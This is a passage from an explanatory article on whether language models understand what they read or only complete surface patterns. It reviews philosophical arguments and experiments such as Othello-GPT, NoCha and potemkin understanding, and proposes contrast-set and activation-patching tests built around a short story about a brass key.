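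A model may refer to an earlier remark without this changing anything else in its reply. In the flossing study, the script continued in much the same way whether or not the chatbot had referred back.

### Failures are selected too

These objections also apply to examples of failure. People share a model's most embarrassing mistakes too, and the same formula shows why they are easy to find. A model that answers 99.9 per cent of questions correctly will make about two mistakes in 2,000 responses, so a screenshot of one mistake doesn't show that the model is unreliable.

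Claude 2.1's original score of 27 per cent is a more serious example, because it came from a whole test rather than a single anecdote. It suggested that the model could not use most of its context window, but adding one phrase nearly removed the problem. On QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about passages of around 5,000 tokens, the model scored 82.8 per cent without worked examples. Claude 3 Opus scored 89.2 per cent, and people scored 93.5 per cent. The two Claude models were much closer in reading comprehension than their needle test results suggested.

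The QuALITY score is less striking than the pizza remark, but it is also better evidence that Opus could use what a text says. The question writers read each passage in full and tried to write questions that could not be answered by skimming. People working under strict time limits got only half of the questions right. The score covers a whole set of questions, so it doesn't depend on anyone picking out a memorable response. It is not conclusive, since some of the stories may have been in the model's training data.

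Some remarks do require an inference, however, even if people shared them because they were impressive. Opus's comment related the pizza sentence to the rest of the documents and gave the user a reason not to trust the claim about figs and goat cheese. A model that could only repeat nearby words might have quoted the sentence, but it would not have produced that comment. One such response is enough to show that a model sometimes does more than copy. To learn how often it does so, we would also need to see the responses that people didn't share.

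## Is pattern completion the opposite of understanding?

Pattern completion can rely on patterns in wording or on patterns in what the wording describes. An induction head that completes "Only the brass" with "key" uses a pattern in the wording. A model may also have learned that when one person gives an object to another, the recipient then has it. If it applies this pattern to Marta, Tomas and Ines, it is tracking who has the key. Both are pattern completion, but only the induction head can work without using what the text says. The common criticism that a model's recall is only pattern completion therefore doesn't show that the model is repeating the text's surface.

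Some philosophers and computer scientists deny that any processing of text alone could amount to understanding. Others think that matching patterns is a large part of understanding, in people as well as in models.

### Form without a world

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They define meaning as the relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends.

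They illustrate this with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable, which the octopus taps. It has never seen the islands, but it is so good at finding statistical patterns that it can eventually impersonate one of the speakers. This works for small talk. Then a bear attacks the other speaker, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, and the octopus has no useful answer.

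The story contains both a prediction and a claim about meaning. The prediction is that a system trained on form will fail when it faces something new. Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears, but this is only a weak test of the prediction, because they have read far more than the small talk of two castaways. The claim about meaning is that the octopus didn't understand the small talk either, even when its replies were perfect, and no amount of good advice would refute this.

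In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding and Large Language Models*, Durt also denies that models understand language. He distinguishes co-text, the text around a word, from context in the full sense, which includes the situation, the speaker's purpose and the world people share. "This is a very insightful paper" can be praise or sarcasm, depending on the context. In Durt's terms, a context window contains only co-text.

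Durt develops the point in reply to the computational linguist Christopher Manning, who holds that understanding meaning is understanding connections between linguistic forms. Manning's example is the shehnai. Someone who has never seen or heard one still learns something about the word from being told that it is like a traditional Indian oboe. Durt replies that this explanation only helps someone who already understands some of its words, and that this understanding ultimately depends on experience outside the text. A person who knew how all the characters in a Chinese book relate to one another, but nothing else about Chinese, would still not know what the book says.

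According to Durt, cameras and motors wouldn't solve the problem, because the model would only receive more data that relates to other data. This argument may also rule out understanding in people, since a brain too receives only signals from the eyes and ears. Durt could answer that things matter to people before they learn any words. A child can learn "cat" from a single example because the animal already has a place in the child's world. But he doesn't describe a test that would show whether a machine had acquired such a world.

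Durt also rejects the description of models as "stochastic parrots", which comes from a 2021 paper by Bender and others. He argues that models recombine patterns of human language use in new ways, and that these patterns are closely tied to the situations in which people used the words. He therefore proposes asking how far processing co-text can compensate for missing context.

Experiments can at least partly address that question. Someone who reads the brass-key story has only the words on the page, but knows from handling keys that a person who gives one away no longer has it. A model must learn this from other texts. Researchers can test whether that difference leads to different answers.

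### A table of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would converse as well as a person, but only by looking up each reply in a table. Block concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour, not only on the behaviour itself. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out that people who think language models merely match memorised statistics in effect treat the models as real-world approximations of Blockhead.

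A fixed table is a poor model of a system that can handle new passages. Suppose that only ten tokens would make sense at each of the roughly 33 positions in the brass-key story. The number of sensible texts of this length would then be

10 × 10 × … × 10 = 10³³

Ten trillion tokens of training data contain at most about 10¹³ passages of any given length, so nearly every possible story is new to a model trained on them. A lookup table has no entry for a new story, so a system that answers questions about one has to break it into parts it can recognise and combine them.

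None of this refutes Block, whose argument only requires that the table be possible in principle. Ruling out a table of whole conversations also doesn't rule out other shallow explanations, such as surface pattern completion. A system that counts which words tend to follow which can continue a sentence it has never seen. If Block is right that the process matters, we have to look at how the model produces its answers.

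### Making sense of nonsense

In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026), the psychologist Gary Lupyan and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google gave models passages that could not be in any lookup table. They replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words with invented words, but kept the word order, small words such as "the", and endings such as "-ed". They asked the models to translate the result into ordinary English.

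The sentence "He dragged a second chair", from an unpublished text, became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" when three of its words were replaced with invented ones. The new sentence could mean almost anything by itself. Given the surrounding passage, which was equally full of invented words, the model translated it as "He dragged a spare chair".

They also tried a sports article on the day the broadcaster ESPN posted it, so the model could not have seen it in training. Here is how Gemini 2.5 Pro's version compares with the original:

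| Original | Gemini's version |
|---|---|
| The Steelers are dealing for Smith | The Giants are after an unnamed player |
| 88 receptions for 884 yards with the Dolphins | 88 receptions for 884 yards with the Eagles |
| Seven years of relative mediocrity before that | Earlier seasons of steady growth |
| A one-year extension for $12 million | A one-year deal for $12 million |

The numbers left in the text probably helped the model recognise that the subject was American football. It also found the general shape of the argument, but it turned mediocrity into growth, the opposite of what the writer had said. The mistake shows that a model can use the form of a text to produce a fluent and plausible version that gets an important claim wrong. It doesn't show that the model would misread the original text, because no reader could have recovered the original word with certainty.

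In another example, someone asked online whether a Dutch breakfast bacon was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 interpreted the nonsense version as a question about the flavour enhancer MSG. When Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas restored only the word "Netherlands", o3 produced a question about Dutch smoked beef that was otherwise very close to the original. A search for matching words could not explain how the name changed o3's interpretation of a passage full of words it had never seen.

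From such examples, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude that pattern matching is "a key ingredient" of intelligence, not an alternative to it. They compare it to the way people use surrounding words to read a blurred one. The published examples are illustrations, and the systematic results have yet to appear, so we don't know how often the models fail. The examples are good evidence against the idea that the models are databases or parrots. But Durt could accept all of them, since the model turns one text into another and a person connects the text to actual football.

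### Grading understanding by mechanism

Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer survey the dispute in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023). Beckmann and Queloz quote their description of concepts as "the fundamental units of understanding in human cognition", and build an account of understanding in models on a similar idea. They assume that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and distinguish three levels according to what happens inside the model:

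| Level | What the model has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One internal representation for different descriptions of the same thing | The Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet |
| State of the world | Connections between concepts that reflect facts, which it may update as they change | The board in Othello-GPT |
| Principled | A compact rule in place of many memorised cases | Small models that suddenly start to solve new problems after long training |

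Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that appeared when a text in any of several languages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, or a picture showed it. To test whether the model used this pattern, they set the pattern's strength to ten times its normal maximum. When a user then asked the model about its own physical form, it replied that it was the bridge.

The Othello example is closer to the problem of following the brass key. Othello is a board game in which a single move can turn over many discs, so a disc may change colour long after a player places it. Researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. They left out every game that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games, and the model still produced legal moves in those games.

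The researchers could read the state of each square from the model's internal numbers. When they changed the internal record of a disc from black to white, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. The model was therefore using its record of the board to choose moves, rather than simply continuing familiar lists of moves.

However, Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on this record towards the end of a game, perhaps because simple shortcuts work well when few squares are left. Beckmann and Queloz think it is normal for a model to mix mechanisms in this way. They recommend asking which mechanism handles a particular task instead of whether language models understand in general. This fits the experiments in which disabling some attention heads damaged a model's token copying and disabling others damaged its translation.

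Othello-GPT shows that a system trained only to predict the next token can learn to track a changing situation. But it learned a single game with 64 squares and perfectly regular rules. Petty and colleagues found that much more capable models lose track of long chains of swaps, so we can't assume that a chatbot has a similar record of everything in a contract.

The framework also depends on the assumption that understanding is a grasp of connections. Someone who accepts this has good reason to grant Othello-GPT some understanding. Durt would deny that the model understands anything about Othello, because for him even a perfect internal board would be a relation between one set of symbols and another.

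### Correct definitions and wrong examples

GPT-4o clearly and correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is. But when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked about the result, it said the words didn't rhyme. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call such combinations potemkins, after the fake villages that supposedly hid the lack of real ones.

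They start from how exams work for people. A student who can define a haiku can usually recognise one and write one too, so a teacher doesn't have to test everything. This works because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a few questions will reveal the mistake.

To make this precise, Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f*\*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* with the property that any person who answers all of them correctly must have the correct interpretation. A model has potemkin understanding if

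*f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, but *f* ≠ *f*\*

In other words, the model passes the test that would be sufficient for a person but still has the concept wrong.

The researchers used definitions as keystones. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. They then had to classify examples, generate examples that met certain conditions, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

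The published rates need some care. Where guessing would be right half the time, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate, so that 1 means chance. Halving those figures gives the actual share of errors:

| Measure | Published rate | Errors or contradictions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 28 |
| Generating examples | 0.40 | 40 |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40 |
| Contradicting its own example | 0.22 | 11 |
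| Disagreeing with its own answer | 0.62 | 31 |

The 11 per cent figure comes from a test in which a model wrote an example or a counterexample of a concept and then judged, in a separate conversation, whether it fitted the concept. The 31 per cent figure comes from a test in which a model wrote new questions related to one it had already answered correctly, answered them, and marked its answers. The researchers also had the model write and mark slightly wrong answers, to catch models that approve everything.

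Mancoridis and colleagues call the last rate a lower bound, since it misses cases where a model approves its own mistakes. But the rate could also overstate misunderstanding. If a model is told to write a wrong answer, accidentally writes a correct one, and then rightly marks it as correct, the rate goes up.

The two tests of self-consistency also rank the same models very differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o contradicted their own examples most often, but were among the three models that disagreed least with their own answers. OpenAI's o3-mini almost never contradicted its own examples, yet disagreed with about a third of its own answers. If both tests measured how coherent a model's concepts are, we would expect their results to be more similar.

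A larger problem is that no group of people did the tasks. The researchers give examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make. Some are convincing, but they don't show how often people who can define "sunk cost fallacy" recognise it in a long online post. Experts labelled the posts, and other readers might reasonably disagree with some of the labels. A few of the literary tasks may also be difficult for models because rhyme depends on sound and models process text as tokens.

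Psychologists have also found people who can state a definition but misapply it. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas describe earlier experiments in which nearly all adults correctly defined an even number, yet often mistook numbers like 798 for odd. Participants agreed that all three-sided polygons are triangles, but left out those with unequal sides when asked to pick out triangles. Some insisted those were not really triangles.

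Defining "even number" isn't a keystone, because some people pass that test and still go wrong. The same may be true of other definitions in the study, and if so, a model's failure to apply a definition would not show that it misunderstands in a way no person does. Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter test that required correct classifications as well as a definition, but passing it predicted a model's performance on further examples only slightly better.

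Despite these objections, a correct definition, like a correct quotation, still doesn't guarantee that the model can use it. But the models tested are now several generations old, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

### Asking people the same questions

Critics also point out that models may solve one version of a problem and fail another that differs only in irrelevant details. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested whether people do the same. They gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios, each with a blank, and asked which of two answers was more likely. The blank was the outcome of an action in some prompts and its cause in others. Each person saw 55 of the 433 prompts.

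The scenarios fell into 11 categories. These are examples from four of them, with people's average accuracy in the whole category:

| Example | Correct answer | People correct in the category (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The cup is empty. Ali pours water in the cup. | The cup is wet | 92 |
| The empty glass is on the table. Ali fills the sink. | The glass is dry | 79 |
| Chicago is North of Ali. Ali turns around. | Chicago is still North | 64 |
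| The box is East of Ali. Ali turns around. | The box is still East | 58 |

People answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 50. Categories that were difficult for people also tended to be difficult for models. For Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers best matched people's, the correlation across categories and question types was 0.89.

The researchers measured each open model's confidence by comparing the scores it gave to the right and wrong answers. Simple statistics about how common or predictable the wording was didn't explain the match between models and people.

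In a further set of scenarios, only the object changed. In one, the coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. 79 per cent of people correctly answered "colder", but fewer than 1 per cent did when the coffee was replaced with stew. People's answers also depended on whether an empty container that someone knocked over was a teapot or a jar, although neither could make the table wet. Such changes affected models too. For these scenarios, the correlation between people and Gemma 4 12B was lower, at 0.40.

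To check whether people were just inattentive, the researchers tested another 70 participants and later repeated the questions they had got wrong. The participants tended to make the same mistakes again, and some wrote justifications for them, so the errors were not all random slips.

But some of them may not be errors of reasoning. Someone who reads that the stew is on the table and Ali turns on the stove may assume that Ali is about to heat the stew, since a story probably wouldn't mention the stove otherwise. "Warmer" is then a sensible guess about what happens next. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the problems are somewhat ambiguous. The questions about compass directions aren't ambiguous in this way, because turning around never changes whether a city is to the north. But on those questions, swapping a nearby object for a distant city had an effect of only about 6 percentage points.

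Studdiford and Lupyan describe both people and models as "content-sensitive", by which they mean that an answer depends on the particular things in a scenario and not only on the abstract relation between them. A reader who treats stew differently from coffee is using knowledge of what the words mean. This is bad for abstract reasoning, but it isn't surface pattern completion. Pattern matching in this sense can therefore include using content.

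The researchers also disabled attention heads in the models and found that heads sensitive to particular objects did more to make the answers resemble people's than heads sensitive to the abstract relation did. They can't run the same test on people. People and models could make similar mistakes for different reasons, and models have learned from text written by people who make these mistakes.

If failing when an irrelevant detail changes shows that a model isn't really reasoning, then by the same standard people aren't either. Studdiford and Lupyan find that conclusion dubious, and it is more plausible to give up the standard. One such failure can't show that a person or a model is incapable of reasoning. People can also step back and notice their mistake, so a fair comparison would give both people and models the chance to reconsider.

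Anyone who argues that models only match patterns because irrelevant changes affect their answers would also have to accept that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 have a stronger claim to reason about such scenarios than most of the people in the experiment. DeepSeek-R1 answered 90 per cent of the questions correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 87 per cent, both better than the participants. Their answers also resembled people's less, because they avoided common human mistakes.

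### Which disagreements can evidence settle?

Suppose two people agree on everything a model does with the brass-key story. It answers "Ines" however the user words the question, changes its answer to "Tomas" after the correction about Thursday, and gives a different answer when researchers alter its internal record of who has the key. One person says the model understands the story, and the other says it doesn't, because it has never held a key. No further experiment with the story will settle their disagreement, because they have different requirements for understanding.

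Durt thinks there is a fact about where meaning comes from, so he would not regard this as just a dispute about a word. But his position doesn't predict a wrong answer about the cellar. Block's doesn't either, because his machine by definition gives the same replies as an intelligent speaker. Block does add a reason to care about how a system produces its answers, which researchers can investigate in real models.

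Other parts of the dispute are open to evidence. The claim that language models only look up stored text is false, since they can interpret new passages. Experiments can also test whether a model uses an internal record of the facts, but the answer for Othello-GPT doesn't settle the question for a chatbot reading a contract. To find out whether models misapply definitions in ways that people don't, researchers would have to give people the tasks that Mancoridis and colleagues gave the models.

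"Understanding" can mean using a text correctly or having experience of the world, and a debate can shift from one meaning to the other unnoticed. A correct inference is evidence that a model used the text, whether or not the model has experience of the world. But tracking the key perfectly doesn't show that a model knows what it is like to be locked out of a cellar.

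## Which tests could tell the two explanations apart?

In the original brass-key story, "Ines" is both the correct answer to "Who could open the cellar on Wednesday?" and the last name mentioned, so both explanations of recall can predict it. A tester can make the predictions differ by changing the story slightly and asking the same question again.

### Four versions of one story

The tester asks the question about each of these texts in a separate conversation:

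1. the original story
2. a rewording: "At the start of the week Marta handed a brass key to Tomas. A day later he passed it to Ines. Nothing else unlocks the room beneath the house."
3. the original with a different second sentence: "On Tuesday Tomas refused to give it to Ines."
4. the original with an extra sentence at the end: "Ines later wrote to Marta."

A model that uses what the story says should answer "Tomas" to the version with the refusal and "Ines" to the others. Surface pattern completion could follow many different rules, so it doesn't predict one particular set of answers. The tester has to name a rule and work out what it would produce. The table does this for two rules, the second of which looks for any form of the verb "give":

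| Version | Correct answer | Last person mentioned | Name after the last "give it to" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ines | Ines | Ines |
| Rewording | Ines | Ines | No match |
| Refusal | Tomas | Ines | Ines |
| Letter to Marta | Ines | Marta | Ines |

The rule of naming the last person mentioned passes the original and the rewording but fails the other two versions. The rule about "give" passes the version with the letter to Marta but fails the rewording, which contains nothing that matches it. The rewording also shares only the word "the" with the question, so searching for the question's words would be of little help to a model. Both rules fail on the refusal, which changes who has the key but keeps nearly all the wording.

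### Scoring by complete sets

A model that picks one of the three names at random each time gets all four answers right with a probability of

(1/3)⁴ = 1/81

or about 1.2 per cent. A model that always answers "Ines" gets three of the four right without reading anything, but it never completes a set. The tester should therefore give credit only for complete sets.

*Contrast set* is the usual name for a group of slightly different items that may have different answers. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) counts a model as consistent on such a set only if it gets every item right. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) works out which consistency scores are possible at a given accuracy. For sets of four, if *a* is the share of single answers that are right and *s* the share of complete sets, then

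max(0, 4*a* − 3) ≤ *s* ≤ *a*

So a model with 75 per cent accuracy could have completed three quarters of the sets or none of them. It completes none if it makes one mistake in every set, as the model that always answers "Ines" does.

The closest precedent for the four versions is *CONDAQA* (2022), a reading test about negation. Trained workers took Wikipedia passages containing a negation and paraphrased the negated sentence, changed which part of it the negation applied to, or removed the negation. Only the paraphrase keeps the original meaning. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) treats the score for whole groups of passages as arguably more important than plain accuracy, for the same reason as with the brass-key sets.

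Answering every question in one set correctly is weak evidence, since random guessing would do that for about one set in 81. The tester needs many sets with different names and objects, and with people in different roles. If Ines were the correct answer three times out of four in every set, a model could learn that pattern from a few examples.

### Running the shortcut as a program

A tester can also write the suspected shortcut as an ordinary program and see how well it does. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) did this in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* for part of MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark for models with memory. That part gives a model a long numbered list of facts, some of which contradict earlier ones, and an instruction that the newer fact counts. People read the score as a measure of "selective forgetting".

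The program contains no language model; it recognises 35 sentence patterns, keeps the latest value of each fact, and links facts when a question needs more than one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp developed it on one of the benchmark's four lists and then ran it unchanged on all four. It answered 80.25 per cent of the 800 questions correctly, and 74.5 per cent of those about the other three lists.

The program follows the rule in the benchmark's own instructions, so its success is legitimate. But that success shows that a high score doesn't require a general ability to judge which statements are out of date. Pavel's joke that he had the brass key would make the same program give a wrong answer.

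The exercise also exposed a problem with the answer key. One list gives the capital of India as New Delhi and later as Grosseto, yet the official answer to a question that depends on this is New Delhi. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found 67 questions whose official answer relies on an overwritten fact, so a model can lose marks on them for following the instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 10.4 per cent of these right, compared with 84.7 per cent of those the program solved. Part of that gap comes from difficulty, since most of the 67 questions require several facts and many concern the longest list. On questions about the longest list that require several facts, Gemini did badly whether or not the program could solve them.

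*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* designs its test around shortcuts. It uses several "lazy reader" programs, which follow simple rules such as trusting the most recently or most frequently mentioned value. Each scenario is generated as a sequence of events, and the correct answer is computed by replaying all of them. A scenario counts as a trap only if at least one lazy reader gets it wrong.

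DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the current answer only 14.9 per cent of the time when it had the whole conversation in its window and written reasoning was switched off. The traps make this figure a poor guide to ordinary conversations. But it shows that a recent model can fail when the easy rules stop working, even though most of these conversations are only about 3,000 tokens long and state explicitly how one fact depends on another.

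### Paired claims about novels

The largest test of this kind for long texts is NoCha, a 2024 benchmark from *One Thousand and One Pairs*. It contains 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 novels, nearly all published in 2023 or 2024. People who had read the books wrote each pair, a true claim and a false one about the same event. In an example on NoCha's website, the true claim is that a character cannot work out what kind of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she can. The "key" turns out to be a cure for a poison, so the model has to connect the claim with a fact revealed elsewhere in the book.

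The model reads the entire novel and judges one claim at a time. The claims come in pairs, one true and one false, and the model gets credit only if it judges both correctly, so guessing scores 25 per cent. GPT-4o, the best of the 11 models in the study, judged 77.5 per cent of the true claims and 75.9 per cent of the false ones correctly, but it judged both claims correctly in only 55.8 per cent of the pairs.

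The published counts explain the difference. GPT-4o attempted 617 pairs. It correctly judged 478 true claims and 468 false claims, and got both claims right in 344 pairs, so it must have called both claims true in 134 pairs and both false in 124. It therefore gave two contradictory claims the same verdict in about 42 per cent of the pairs. Ordinary scoring would have given it half marks for each of these.

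Pair scoring also reveals when a model favours one answer. When GPT-4o received only five short excerpts from the novel, it judged 90 per cent of the false claims correctly but only 33.7 per cent of the true ones, because it called most claims false. Its score for pairs was 28.2 per cent, close to what guessing would give.

Other readers of the same books agreed with the labels for 148 of 152 claims (97.4 per cent). This figure is for single claims, so it should be compared with GPT-4o's results of about 77 per cent, not its score for pairs.

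*CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview led the benchmark with 67.4 per cent as of February 2025. *PRELUDE* (2025) later tested whether models could tell if an invented backstory for a character fits the novel, for instance one in which Faria from *The Count of Monte Cristo* joins the Jesuits and goes to Goa. The best system was more than 15 per cent behind people. All of these models are now several generations old.

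Paired scoring is less reliable if a system can tell which claims are paired. Once it knows that exactly one of two claims is true, it only has to choose the more plausible one, and guessing gets half of the pairs right instead of a quarter. On claims about scientific papers in *SciTrue* (2026), GPT-5.5 got 69.9 per cent of the pairs right, while a combination of three models with software that used the pairing got 93.5 per cent. The order of the claims' identification numbers also revealed some answers. A tester should therefore keep the four versions of the brass-key story in separate conversations, in random order. Otherwise, a model could notice that only one sentence had changed and infer that the answer probably had too.

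### Reworded and indirect questions

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, measured how much models depend on familiar wording. They took 100 questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in two ways. The paraphrase used entirely different words. The indirect version described the main people or things in the question by a property or event instead of naming them. These are the percentages of correct answers:

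| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 67.7 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9 | 46.9 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3 | 69.8 | 68.8 |
| Average | 61.5 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Reddy and Karmakar conclude that a meaningful part of the models' scores comes from familiarity with the questions, which are widely available online. Scores fell most in law and ethics, by 19.8 percentage points on the indirect versions of the questions.

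The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. GPT-4o wrote the new versions and did better on its paraphrases than on the originals, so its style may have affected the results. If some of its rewrites accidentally changed the correct answer, scores would fall the most for the models that knew the most original answers, and they did. An indirect question also takes an extra step to answer, so it may be harder even for someone who has never seen the original. DeepSeek-R1's score of 29.2 per cent is barely better than guessing among four options, which suggests a fault in how the researchers ran it or read its answers. The average drop for indirect questions is 7.0 points when the paper lists results by model but 11.5 when it lists them by subject, although both averages should cover the same answers.

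The study also tests what models learned in training, since it gives them no passage to read. NoLiMa is closer to the problem of recall because the answer is in the window and only the wording of the question makes it hard to find. A tester should have people answer the reworded versions of the brass-key sets first, because if they don't all say "Ines", the rewording has changed more than the surface.

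### Further controls

A model might be biased toward one of the names regardless of the story. To check, the tester can remove the passage and ask the model to choose between Marta, Tomas and Ines. GPT-5.1 solved almost no CL-bench tasks without their documents, which is the result a tester hopes for. The tester can also remove one sentence at a time. Without the sentence about Tuesday, the answer should change to "Tomas". If the model still answers "Ines", it cannot have got her name from the story.

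The people in the story are invented, but the situation is ordinary, so a model could answer from a general expectation that whoever receives a key can use it. The tester can add an invented rule that contradicts this expectation, such as "The key works only for the last person who gave it away." The correct answer is then "Tomas", but a model that relies on how keys normally work would still answer "Ines".

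Changing the names in a well-known text is not enough to make it new to a model. *One Thousand and One Pairs* reports that GPT-4 Turbo recognised novels from excerpts whose main names had been replaced for another benchmark, and identified the replacements. A published test can also end up in later training data, so the public release of NoCha is only a small sample based on classic books.

Asking a model for the lines that support its answer can expose a correct answer that rests on the wrong evidence. For the original story, the model should cite the handover on Tuesday and the sentence about the cellar. Three NoCha researchers checked models' explanations for correct verdicts on novels the researchers had read, and found mistakes in 16.9 per cent of Claude 3 Opus's explanations and 65.9 per cent of Gemini 1.5 Flash's. GPT-4o correctly rejected one claim about a thriller but supported its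 verdict with a quotation that doesn't appear in the book. In *PRELUDE*, the gap between models and people grew to more than 30 per cent when the reasoning had to be correct as well as the verdict.

Correct citations don't show that the model used those lines to reach its answer, since it may have found them afterwards. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which models wrote plausible explanations that did not reflect how they had reached their answers. The tester can test for this by editing the written reasoning partway through, for example by replacing "Tomas gave the key to Ines" with "Tomas gave the key to Pavel". If the model then answers "Pavel", it was relying on the written reasoning. If it still answers "Ines", it may have ignored that reasoning, or it may have gone back to the story and corrected the mistake.

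The story doesn't mention an attic, so a model should decline to answer "Who could open the attic on Wednesday?" A model that completes the familiar pattern would say "Ines". AbsenceBench showed that models can be good at finding what is in a text and still fail to report what is missing. Wang and colleagues ran a related test, replacing the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". On a set of science questions, the accuracy of all six models fell sharply, but it hardly changed when "none of the above" was an extra wrong option. The models seemed to depend on seeing the right answer among the options. They may also have learned from exams that "none of the above" is rarely correct, so the drop is an imprecise measure of their ability to recognise missing information.

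Finally, the tester can put several thousand words of other text between the story and the question. This makes it harder for the model to answer by continuing from nearby words. It also tests whether the model can still use a representation it formed earlier, since it may form one without using it. Length can harm a model in several ways, so a failure after the delay is hard to interpret unless the tester also asks the question immediately after the story. NoCha included such a comparison for collections of short stories. Claude 3 Opus's score for pairs fell by as much as 44.5 points when it received a whole collection instead of the one relevant story, while the Gemini models lost little. The claims were the same for both lengths, so Claude's failures on the longer texts were not all failures to understand the story.

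### Training on similar puzzles

A model may pass the four-version test because it was trained on thousands of stories about people who exchange objects. An experiment by Pham and colleagues gives an idea of how far such training carries over. They had language models summarise and outline old novels, write true and false claims from the outlines, and explain why each claim was true or false. They then trained small models on 16,000 of the claims.

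Llama-3.1-8B improved from 27.9 to 76.0 per cent on new pairs of the same kind, about books outside its training set, but only from 16.5 to 32.2 per cent on NoCha. Guessing would be expected to score 25 per cent, so the model went from below chance to a little above it, and some of the gain may come from no longer giving the same verdict on both claims. Pham and colleagues think the difference arises because people wrote NoCha's claims and often asked about details that an outline leaves out. A test that used only machine-written claims would have greatly overstated how well the model could check claims about a novel.

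A model that has learned from puzzles how to work out who ends up with an object can still be using what a new story says, but it may not do as well on other kinds of text. Mancoridis and colleagues note that a score on a set of questions still predicts performance on further questions from the same source. A high score on stories about a brass key is therefore evidence that the model will do well on more stories of that kind, but much weaker evidence that it will understand a contract that passes a right from one company to another.

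A more elaborate shortcut could also pass all four versions. It might find the last verb of giving and name the recipient, or name the giver if a word of refusal is nearby. The tester can defeat this rule with "On Tuesday Tomas refused to keep it and gave it to Ines." Someone could then add an exception for that sentence, and the tester could write another version. No finite list of stories rules out every possible rule. But each exception makes the rule depend more on who did what to whom, and at some point it is no longer reasonable to call it a surface rule.

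### Changing a fact inside the model

Behavioural tests infer how a model works from its answers. With activation patching, a researcher can test whether the same internal information about the key affects several answers. This requires a second story of the same length, in which Tomas gives the key to Pavel instead of Ines. The researcher runs the model on both stories and copies some of the internal values from the sentence about Tuesday in Pavel's story into the run on the original. The model then answers several questions, each in a separate run:

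| Question | Answer before patching | Answer if the patch changed the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Who could open the cellar on Wednesday? | Ines | Pavel |
| Whom should Marta ask for her key? | Ines | Pavel |
| Could Ines open the cellar on Wednesday? | Yes | No |
| Who had the key on Monday evening? | Tomas | Tomas |
| What opens the cellar? | The brass key | The brass key |

If the model uses the patched information as a record of who has the key, every answer that depends on it should change and the others should stay the same. The yes-or-no question is especially useful because a patch that only makes the model more likely to write "Pavel" could change the first two answers, but it would not turn "yes" into "no".

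The result depends on which values the researcher copies. Values from the position just before the answer may already contain the finished answer. Copying the values from every layer across the whole sentence would have the same effect as editing the text, so it would add nothing to a behavioural test. The researcher therefore has to copy only selected values from the story itself, and compare the result with a patch from an unrelated text to check that the disturbance alone doesn't change the answers.

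If the patch fails, the model may still use the content. Tang and colleagues found signs that models combine the relevant statements only when a question arrives. If so, there may be no single record of the key's owner to change before then. The model may also hold the same fact in several places, so that the unpatched copies preserve the old answer.

Ablation can test whether a component matters for stories in particular. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) disables representations related to narrative and measures the effect on two tests about stories. In one, the model must identify the coherent ending. Elementary science questions serve as a control because they require a model to combine facts but not to follow characters or events. Worse performance on both kinds of task would suggest that the ablation had harmed the model's general abilities.

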